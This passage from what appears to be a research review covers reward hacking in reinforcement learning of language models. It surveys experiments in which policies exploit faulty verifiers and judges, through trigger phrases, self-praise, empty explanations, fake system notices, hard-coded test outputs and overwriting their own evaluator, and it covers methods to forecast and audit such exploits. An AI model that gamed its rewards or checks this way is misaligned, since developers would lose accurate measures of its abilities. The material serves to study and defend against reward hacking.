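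The same fault can also be harmless to one model and ruinous to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as it did with an error-free verifier. The verifier that accepts near misses only held back the first two models, but it made the instruction-tuned model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. This is probably because the instruction-tuned model could already produce nearly correct answers, so becoming more accurate earned it no extra reward.

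### Conditional advantage

To explain which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues defined a quantity called conditional advantage. Take a sample of outputs and let S be the set of those that contain the trigger t. For each output y, let A*(y) be the advantage it would receive from an error-free check. The conditional advantage is the average over S:

C(t) = (1 / |S|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S

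The value is positive when outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their group, and negative when they are correct less often.

A group of four answers shows why conditional advantage differs from an error rate. Suppose one answer is correct and three are wrong. With an error-free check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = +0.5, while a phrase that appears only in a single wrong answer has −0.5. Whichever phrase a faulty verifier accepts, its false-positive rate is 33%, because each phrase appears in one of the three wrong answers. But rewarding the first phrase also reinforces a style of answer that is often right, while rewarding the second reinforces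 one that is usually wrong.

The team tested this idea on OLMo3-7B. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and listed the three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each against a verifier that accepted any answer containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
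|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, so the two verifiers began with similar error rates. "To the result" appears in normal worked solutions ("add 740.756 to the result"), and the policy that learned to use it still got most sums right. The policy that learned to use "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, repeated the prompt over and over without answering.

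Initial frequency explains the difference between the second row and the last. The two phrases have nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but "let me verify" was about half as common at the start, and the policy stopped using it and learned to do the sums. A correct answer earns full reward with or without the trigger, so using the trigger competes with answering correctly. A trigger that the policy seldom samples gets less reinforcement while accuracy is still low.

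A fault that works only some of the time can also go unexploited. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the fault at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so it is the same however often the fault works. Average reward does not explain the result either, because at the start a wrong answer with the word earned 0.5 on average, while an ordinary answer, right about one time in five, earned about 0.2. The policy still did not adopt the word, probably because correct answers were more common from the start and spread faster. That would have been hard to predict from the verifier's error rate.

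Egashira and colleagues repeated their main runs with three seeds and again with a 32-billion-parameter model, and each trigger produced the same kind of outcome. The phrase experiment had only one run per phrase, so its general trend is better supported than the result for any single phrase.

This is strong evidence against relying on a single error rate, but it does not show that only training is informative. The team measured both frequency and conditional advantage on the frozen base model, before any of the runs. This was possible because they had planted the trigger themselves and could check every answer exactly. A developer who uses a real judge usually has neither a known trigger nor an exact way to check answers.

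### Judge biases that surface late or never

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers have a judge score each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric-based reward. An ordinary judge scored each response, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect bonuses without improving.

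The experiments tested four features on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Hacking counted as having started at the first step where two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the total reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instruction following | Onset, health questions |
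|---|---|---|
| Certain words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | step 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | step 478 | step 460 |
| A set output format | step 301 | no hacking |

The second and fourth rows are the best support for the view. The policy exploited the bonus for blessings first on health questions but never on instruction following. The reverse was true of the bonus for output format. An audit that tested only whether the judge rewards the feature would have given the same result in both columns.

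The hacking made the model worse at answering health questions. The starting model scored 42.8 on a benchmark of such questions. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also asked why some biases took so much longer to appear. Over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, they compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and appeared last. The three features with the earliest onsets had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. There are only six points, and the order is not perfect, since the third-earliest feature had the highest ratio. Still, the result fits Egashira and colleagues' finding, because both measures reflect whether the rewarded feature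 accompanies good work.

A model may also find a bias without being able to exploit it reliably. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature spread quickly after onset. The exception was the output format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and changing the bonus made almost no difference. When asked for that format, the untrained model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

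### Reward hacking that failed to appear

The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to produce reward hacking. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter model that played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The true reward was for solving the puzzle, with more for solving it sooner. The faulty reward gave points for coloured tiles, and its later versions gave more for yellow than for green.

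The author calculated in advance how much a policy could gain by collecting tiles instead of solving the puzzle. When the reward was averaged over turns, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.04. When it was summed over turns, so that longer games earned more reward, the gain rose to about 1.2, since a tile collector would total 3.2 to 3.4 and a fast solver about 2. In games sampled from the starting model, the longer ones already earned more. The author predicted hacking in each of the last four runs and was wrong every time.

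The sixth run came closest to hacking. Between the 60th and 80th groups of games, the average game length rose to 6 turns and the training reward climbed, as the author had expected. By the 100th group, the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns, and the finished policy showed no sign of hacking. The seventh run removed the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, but the finished policy still did not collect more tiles.

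The model could learn the exploit. After learning by imitation from a scripted tile collector, it had a tile score (averaged over turns) of 0.521, compared with about 0.39 for the starting model, and it solved only 12.5% of its games. The reward was therefore exploitable and the gain was large, but GRPO did not produce a policy that kept the exploit.

The null result comes from one seed, one small model and short runs. The temporary rise in the sixth run is another reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment they attribute to Wu, in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying, but later in the same training run it succeeded. The Wordle post does not show whether tile collecting would have come back in a longer run.

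### When the hacks present at the start take over

Moya and colleagues explain mathematically why the same kind of error can spread in one run and stay harmless in another. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, then the training reward is p and the true reward is p(1 − q).

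They model training as gradient flow, an idealised process in which the policy's weights move continuously in the direction that raises the training reward fastest, with no sampling noise. Under gradient flow p never falls, but q can move either way. The true reward changes at the rate

(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first term is what the policy gains as the verifier accepts more of its outputs, and the second is what it loses as those outputs shift toward hacks. Reward hacking occurs if the loss exceeds the gain at any moment. Take a policy with p = 40% and q = 25%, which is correct 30% of the time. If p rises to 41% and q to 26%, the policy is correct 30.3% of the time, so it has improved even though hacks are more common. If p rises to 41% but q rises to 28%, the policy is correct only 29.5% of the time.

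The direction in which q moves depends on how the three kinds of output are related inside the model. Let s_C, s_H and s_R be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues proved that the share of hacks grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · ‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q when the directions are held fixed, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs, and negative if they favour correct outputs over hacks. When q is small, a negative first term can outweigh the second and make hacks rarer.

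In simulations of a simple one-step decision problem, the true reward rose along with the training reward when hacks made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start. At 30%, the true reward rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Finding some hacks in a frozen-model test therefore does not establish that reward hacking will follow.

The training reward rose in all three cases, and nothing else in the training log distinguished them. This qualifies the claim that only training shows what gets exploited, because the behaviour arises in training but is visible only in the gold check.

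They also tested the theory on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the model had first been trained on examples, 30% of which were hacks, the result shows how completely hacks can take over but doesn't show how often that happens when a policy has to find them itself.

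### One run is one draw

Training involves random sampling, so a policy may find a loophole in one run and miss it in the next. Li and colleagues trained a small policy against the same judge on two sets of mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each set. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the run's 8,000 outputs. Five of the ten runs collapsed on the first set and three of the ten on the second, so a developer who ran the experiment only once on either set could have reported a collapse or no collapse.

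If a run has a 30% chance of collapse, a single run will probably be clean, and three runs will all be clean 34% of the time (0.7³). The developer would need nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Three clean runs rule out only collapse rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. Egashira and colleagues saw much less variation between seeds, perhaps because each of their verifiers had one fault that could be exploited every time.

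Results also vary between models. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Khalifa, eight models could overwrite the program that tested their code, but only two learned to do so without first seeing examples. A training run in which one model doesn't learn to cheat is therefore weak evidence that another won't. The published evidence also covers few model families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

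The length of the run also matters. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 300, they would have seen hacking in three of their eight settings instead of six. They suggest the remaining two might also have shown hacking in much longer runs, because the rewarded features are rare in those tasks. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but a longer run might change any null result, including Zhang's finding that weak programming tests did no measurable harm in runs of several hundred steps.

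A training run that ends in hacking may reveal only one of the verifier's faults. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every output by about step 50, so exploiting a second loophole could have added little reward after that. A developer who repairs the first fault has to train again to find out whether there is another.

All this means the method takes a lot of compute. In the phrase experiment, a single sample of 10,240 answers gave the frequency and conditional advantage of all the candidate phrases. Each training run tested only one phrase, and it generated up to 76,800 answers and updated the model's weights up to 300 times.

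## The case for measuring the policy and the verifier together

Supporters of the third view argue that the risk from a loophole depends on both the policy and the verifier. For example, a judge that accepts a lone "{" is a danger only if the policy sometimes writes one. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach the outputs that trigger it. A developer can measure both the policy and the verifier with fixed weights, and so might be able to forecast the risk without doing the training run.

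### Counting rewards in advance

Lyu and colleagues offer the simplest forecast of this kind. They express a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × FPR

The runs used 32 prompts with eight outputs each, or 256 outputs per step. A policy might sometimes skip the problem and claim that an advanced method has confirmed its answer, and at other times write an empty explanation of why its answer must be right.

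| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |
| Empty explanation | 1% | 90% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 |

An audit of the judge alone would rank the empty explanation as the worse fault. Ranking by exposure puts the boast first, because it initially receives a third more rewards. Each reward makes a pattern more common, which leads to more rewards, so a small early lead can grow quickly. If a pattern starts to spread rapidly after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the step at which it does so should be inversely proportional to its exposure.

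### What one reward is worth

Exposure leaves out how far each reward moves the policy. In GRPO that depends on how many other outputs in the group the judge accepts. Let q be the accepted share of a group of eight. The mean reward is q, so each accepted output lies 1 − q above the mean and each rejected one lies q below it. The squared deviations add up to 8q(1 − q), and dividing by seven gives the variance. The advantage of an accepted output is therefore

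(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

In the sorting example, three of eight programs passed, so q = 0.375 and the advantage is 1.21, as before. On hard prompts, where the judge accepts about a fifth of the outputs, the advantage is √3.5 = 1.87. On easy prompts, where q = 0.64, it is √0.492 = 0.70. An accepted exploit therefore counts 2.7 times as much on hard prompts as on easy ones.

Rejections matter too, because they push the pattern down. A pattern earns FPR on average, while the group as a whole earns q, so its expected advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. Lyu and colleagues combine this with propensity in an expected-advantage score, where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts:

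score = propensity × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

| Pattern | Score at q₀ = 0.2 | Score at q₀ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Boast | +0.0200 | −0.0017 |
| Empty explanation | +0.0175 | +0.0054 |

The boast is still slightly more likely than an ordinary answer to earn the reward on hard prompts. On easy prompts the ordinary answer is now more likely to earn it, so training discourages the boast. The boast's exposure is 3.1 in both cases.

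The score approximates an exact identity. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a training step obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be a fixed measure of some trait of an output, and let ω be the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

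change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

For a pattern that an output either has or lacks, the covariance equals the pattern's propensity times the average of ω − 1 over the outputs that have it. If training changed each output's probability in proportion to that output's own advantage, the covariance would equal the expected-advantage score times a constant. Real updates depart from this proportionality because all outputs share the same weights. Computing ω also requires the checkpoint after the step, so the Price equation can be applied only after the step, whereas the score uses only what a developer can measure beforehand.

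Soubki and colleagues also give an example of a trait that spread without being directly rewarded. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in the tests.

### Fourteen planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues could not test exposure on the patterns their policy produced naturally, because the few that appeared before training would have earned at most 0.03 rewards per step, even from a judge that accepted them all. They instead planted patterns by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with strings from 14 families, including "{", "True", gibberish and instructions addressed to the judge. Each string replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples,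 and these rates rotated across three seeds so that every string appeared at every rate. The policy's propensity to produce each string therefore varied independently of what the judges accepted.

The researchers measured the false positive rate by testing each string on seven judges across 471 problems. They measured propensity by sampling each fine-tuned policy 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones. The unmodified model had solved the hard problems 16.6% of the time and the easy ones 76.1%. They recorded every score before training, then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each. Of these runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three seeds. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the remaining three were controls without planted patterns.

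The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had already ranked highest by exposure, including five runs in which that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

| Score measured before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage | 12 of 12 | 0.993 |
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
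| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. Choosing a judge by its ordinary accuracy did worse than chance. FPR alone did well, probably because the judges almost always rejected many of the patterns, which any audit would rule out. An auditor who only wanted a shortlist of dangerous patterns would have lost little by ignoring the policy. Measuring the policy helped most in deciding which pattern on the shortlist would come first.

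On the three further judges, exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in all five runs that had one, while FPR alone predicted it in three. The AUROC was 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for FPR alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Exposure also separated the runs with exploitation from those without. On hard problems, 13 runs had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92 rewards per step, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of them. It exploited nothing in the eight runs below that level. This agreement is partly by construction, because the threshold is the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the core runs. The threshold correctly classified eight of the nine runs with new judges.

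The timing followed the expected rule closely. A line fitted to the 12 first events gives

step of first exploitation ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For the invented example above, this puts the boast at about step 89 and the empty explanation at about step 119.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

In twelve pairs of core runs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not spread.

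The judges were no stricter on easy problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns' outputs at both levels. But they accepted more of the group's other outputs on easy problems, which made an accepted exploit's advantage smaller. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems, giving an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The expected-advantage score includes this effect, so its AUROC is higher than that of exposure. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but an exploit's advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems.

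Other experiments fit this explanation. In an evaluator-overwriting experiment that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Wu, hacking returned most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and found that hacking became dominant earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. The comparison by Lyu and colleagues is not entirely clean, because their hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

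### Forecasts recorded before the runs

A score can fit past runs well and still predict new ones poorly, so Lyu and colleagues made ten more forecasts and recorded each one before its run began.

Four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, to imitate a repair. The researchers chose cases in which exposure and FPR predicted different patterns once the block was in place. Exposure predicted correctly in three of the four runs and FPR in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so sampling the notice gave the policy almost no advantage, and the notice never spread. The expected-advantage score ranked the notice lower but put another wrong pattern first. In two of the four runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had originally exploited first.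 Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

The other six runs each planted only two patterns, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher FPR. Both patterns from the invented example appear here, with similar rates. Cells with two numbers show results for two seeds.

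| Exploited first | Other planted pattern | Exposure of the first | Exposure of the other | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | Empty explanation | 3.33, 3.37 | 1.35, 0.89 | 82, 81 | 60, 50 |
| "{" | "Thought process:" | 4.33, 4.55 | 1.46, 1.24 | 62, 59 | 40, 40 |
| Empty explanation | Fake system notice | 3.23, 3.66 | 1.43, 1.55 | 84, 74 | 60, 50 |

Exposure predicted the right pattern all six times. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first two rows, and propensity alone in the third. Exploitation came earlier than predicted in every run, though always inside the recorded 90% window. These were clear cases by design. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the leading pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times that of the second-highest, and they dropped another pair of patterns because their measurements could not reliably separate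 exposure from propensity. The runs therefore provide little evidence about closer cases.

The main experiment also included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' study, in which the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge but not the less accurate one. Lyu and colleagues gave both judges the same three starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three seeds and the less accurate judge in one. That was also the only seed in which the less accurate judge's highest exposure passed 1.92.

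Because the starting policies were identical, only the judges' FPRs can explain this difference. The two judges had looked similar on empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' probes, but Lyu and colleagues measured FPRs of 63% and 13% for the single string "{". An audit of the judges alone could have found the gap if it had tested the exact strings the policy produces, but identifying those strings requires sampling the policy.

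### Planted habits and rare patterns

All of this evidence depends on planted patterns. The three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In another run without planted patterns, against a judge known to be easy to fool, the policy produced a pattern in five of 76,800 samples and never exploited the judge. In the main runs, the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than accidental contamination would probably add. The six later runs are more realistic but cover only three pairs of patterns and two judges.

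Policies do find such loopholes without help, as Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy did after about 450 iterations. If that policy had started with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's natural exposure of 0.03, the fitted line would have predicted exploitation only after more than 10,000 steps. The models and training settings differ, so the comparison is rough. Either the larger policy produced these outputs far more often from the start, or the rule fails for rare patterns. The planted runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because every run that led to exploitation started with an exposure of at least 1.92.

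Rare patterns are also hard to measure. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, which still allows an exposure as high as 0.19. At that exposure, extrapolating the same line well beyond its data would put the first exploitation at around step 1,500. Not seeing a pattern in the sample is therefore some reassurance about a run of 300 steps, but much less about a run of several thousand.

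The forecast also covers only patterns that someone has already named. Lyu and colleagues' detectors recognise 14 families of output that contain no real attempt at the problem. A wrong solution that reads like ordinary work fits none of these families, and a larger policy might discover another pattern. In one set of unplanted runs that Gupta and Joshi survey, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. An auditor could have predicted this only by thinking to count empty outputs.

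Their tests used one policy, one training algorithm and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Nobody has yet shown that exposure ranks loopholes correctly for a large model that writes software, where an exploit may take many steps and depend on the task's details.

### When a second loophole takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first pattern the policy exploits but not later ones. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, another pattern spread later. In one run with boasts and empty explanations, the policy exploited the boast at step 50. By step 70 it was exploiting the empty explanation, which had an exposure of only 0.89 before training and eventually replaced the boast.

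The advantage formula explains the change. Once boasts fill most of each group, the judge accepts about 60% of all outputs, so q is about 0.6. A boast's expected advantage is then close to zero, while an empty explanation, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, still has an expected reward well above the group's average. In all six runs, the later pattern had the higher FPR.

The audit can therefore list the patterns that could take over, but a pattern can do so only if the policy is still producing it by then. In the other run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped producing the empty explanation, and the boast stayed in place. The second loophole may matter more than the first to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave after training.

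### Errors that work on many prompts

Exposure also counts all rewards equally, whichever prompts they come from. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt can make an output more likely on others, and a rejection can make it less likely. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per prompt, so its false-positive rate never changed. They varied the number of prompts on which it accepted the same wrong answer.

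Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each accepted error worked on only one prompt, training cut that share to 2.5%. When a single error worked on all 64 prompts, the share ended at 16%, with large differences between seeds. With sampled GRPO instead of exact gradients, the share fell by 10 percentage points when each error worked on one prompt and rose by 66 when a single error worked on all of them. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

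According to Li, Pandey and Chen's analysis, whether sharing across prompts favours a wrong answer depends on how much of the model's probability of giving that answer falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it. Sharing favours the answer when this fraction exceeds the overall rate at which the verifier accepts the model's answers, with each prompt weighted by how strongly an update on it affects the others. If all prompts affect each other equally and the model gives the wrong answer equally often on each, this reduces to the expected-advantage condition, that the verifier must accept the wrong answer more often than it accepts the model's answers on average. When the prompts differ, the location of the verifier's errors matters as well as their number. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the error common to all prompts left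 the model more accurate than removing scattered ones, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The model has only about 100,000 parameters and the errors were planted, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to language models.

A result from *SimHack* may show the same effect at a larger scale. In one of its two settings, a program earned full reward for passing the example tests printed in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those tests, ordinary mistakes were fairly common and blatant hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Ordinary mistakes would have had the higher exposure if counted as one pattern, but they are many different bugs that each pass on a few problems, while hard-coding works on all of them. Such a forecast therefore depends on how the auditor sorts outputs into patterns.

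### The same policy under different training settings

Deng and colleagues challenge the idea that measuring the policy and the verifier is enough. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of outputs per prompt. Exposure includes the number of outputs, but not the learning rate or the order of the problems.

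Their own forecast also uses training runs, but ones that take less compute. They built a small simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else for each problem. They fitted it to real runs to estimate how a reward for one kind of output on one problem changes the probabilities on the others. After fitting to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for eight training plans of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. When they used five real runs of each plan to predict the median of five more, the error was 23.5%, because runs of the same plan vary so much.

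The simulator also helped choose the order of the problems. In real training, four orderings chosen this way delayed the onset of reward hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. A developer who uses this method can get a forecast without training the target model, but still has to train a smaller model on the same problems with the same loophole.

### Forecasting from the first update

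Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, made a forecast that needs no list of patterns. They sampled outputs from a policy with fixed weights, used a strong verifier to find the hacks among the accepted ones, and calculated how hard the next update would push on all the hacks together. Their quantity, the hack mass J, adds up the advantages A of the hacks in each group, divides by the group size K, and sums over groups:

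J = Σ over groups of (1/K) · Σ A, taken over the hacks in the group

Within a group, this measure is the share of outputs that are hacks times their average advantage. It is close to the expected-advantage score, but it uses the actual groups instead of an average acceptance rate and covers every hack the strong verifier can detect. In the sorting example, the one accepted wrong program has an advantage of +1.21 in a group of eight and contributes 1.21/8 = +0.15.

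The researchers wanted to know which audits during training would stop a policy from hacking. In their runs, the strong verifier checked some of the accepted outputs and lowered the reward of any hack it caught. The faulty sorting program's contribution to J would become −0.07 if an audit gave it a reward of 0, and −0.22 if the audit gave it −1. The penalty matters more when every accepted output in the group is a hack. A reward of 0 then makes all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group, while a reward of −1 exactly reverses the training signal.

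They tested the forecast on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters in two programming environments, starting from checkpoints where about a quarter of the outputs were already hacks. For each planned run, they calculated J on about 1,000 prompts. If J was negative, they predicted that hacking would fall below 2% of outputs in the last ten of 40 steps. If it was positive, they predicted that hacking would stay at 10% or more. The forecast held in 33 of 39 runs. They had committed to the forecast before training in 16 of the 39, and it held in 13 of those. The other three ended between the two thresholds, closer to the predicted one.

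The outcomes were not obvious in advance. In one environment, the researchers audited about a third of the accepted outputs and compared two ways of choosing them. Starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted outputs reduced hacking to 0.16% or less in all three seeds. Choosing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, let hacking rise to between 36% and 52%, compared with 53% without audits. The difference again comes from the advantage formula, which gives a hack the largest advantage when few other outputs in its group pass. The researchers also correctly forecast that, when starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted outputs, auditing a tenth of the accepted outputs would fail and auditing a fifth would succeed.

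J leaves out the directions in which different outputs move the weights. A hack with a negative advantage can still become more common if reinforcing similar correct outputs also raises its probability. Moya and colleagues' growth condition includes this overlap between update directions. Its omission from J may be why the size of J was a poor guide even when its sign was a good one. In one comparison, an auditing rule had a more negative J throughout training than the rule it was meant to improve on, but ended with more hacking (47.8% against 31.3%). A follow-up analysis of single updates did not find the cause.

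The forecast also applies only near the policy for which it was calculated. In one run with a very heavy penalty, hacking fell for about 15 steps and then began to rise. When Li, Wang and colleagues recalculated J at step 40 and continued training, the forecast was below 10%, but hacking reached 40.5%. Moya and colleagues' condition is limited in the same way because it describes the current policy and can stop holding as training changes that policy.

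All 39 runs started from a policy that already hacked often, so the results concern whether hacking will persist, not whether it will begin. The researchers did not compare J with a simpler predictor, and 23 of the forecasts came from applying the rule to runs outside the preregistered set. The method also needs a strong verifier that can label every accepted output in the sample. Any hack that this verifier misses counts as a correct answer in J.

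## Does training select errors the model already makes or produce new ones?

Exposure, the expected-advantage score and the hack mass all depend on sampling a policy's outputs, so they cover only behaviour in the sample. If training only changes how often a policy produces outputs it could already produce, a large enough sample from the starting model will contain every exploit that training could reinforce. But sampling the starting model can't reveal behaviour that it lacks and training creates, so a developer would have to train a policy to find it. Much of the dispute between the three views is about which of these happens.

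Strictly speaking, training selects errors the model could already make. A language model assigns some probability to every possible string of tokens, so training can only raise or lower probabilities that were already above zero. For their Price equation, Soubki and colleagues assume that any output possible after a training step was also possible before it, so a trait that no output shows cannot spread. The equation also holds for a whole run if ω is an output's final probability divided by its starting probability.

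But ω can be enormous. If an exploit has a starting probability of one in a billion, no developer will find it by sampling, so for practical purposes it is new. Whether training produces new errors in this sense depends on how common exploits are in the starting model, which seems to vary by the kind of exploit.

### Weak tests that rewarded existing mistakes

Zhang's experiment with weak programming tests is the strongest evidence that training selects errors the model already makes. It compared models that differed only in whether their reward came from a weak test suite or a much larger one. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, five times with each suite, and then repeated the design with two other small models.

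Zhang preregistered the main tests, recording the questions and the thresholds for judging them before the data existed. The results Zhang labels exploratory came from analyses chosen later, so they deserve less weight.

The first preregistered question was whether weak tests would harm performance on problems outside the training set. As already described, they inflated the training reward but caused no measured harm. The upper bound on the held-out deficit was half the margin Zhang set in advance. Both sets of models improved on held-out MBPP problems by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so the small gap does not mean training failed.

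Zhang also tested whether an audit could show where the false reward would fall. From the 16 programs that the untrained model wrote for each problem, Zhang calculated a leakiness score:

leakiness = programs that pass the weak tests but fail the extra ones / programs that pass the weak tests

During training, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was strongly correlated with this score across 216 problems. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the problems identically, and it was still 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the problems the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

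| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and false reward (preregistered) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on flagged problems (preregistered) | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that contained wrong code (exploratory) | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Held-out deficit from weak tests on flagged problems (exploratory) | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive but inconclusive |

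The third row is well below 100% because the extra tests sometimes reject good code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the main runs and confirmed 1,342 (47.6%) as wrong. An earlier version of the review rules had given 68.8%. The last row changes sign between models, so it gives no consistent evidence that weak tests caused hidden damage on the leaky problems.

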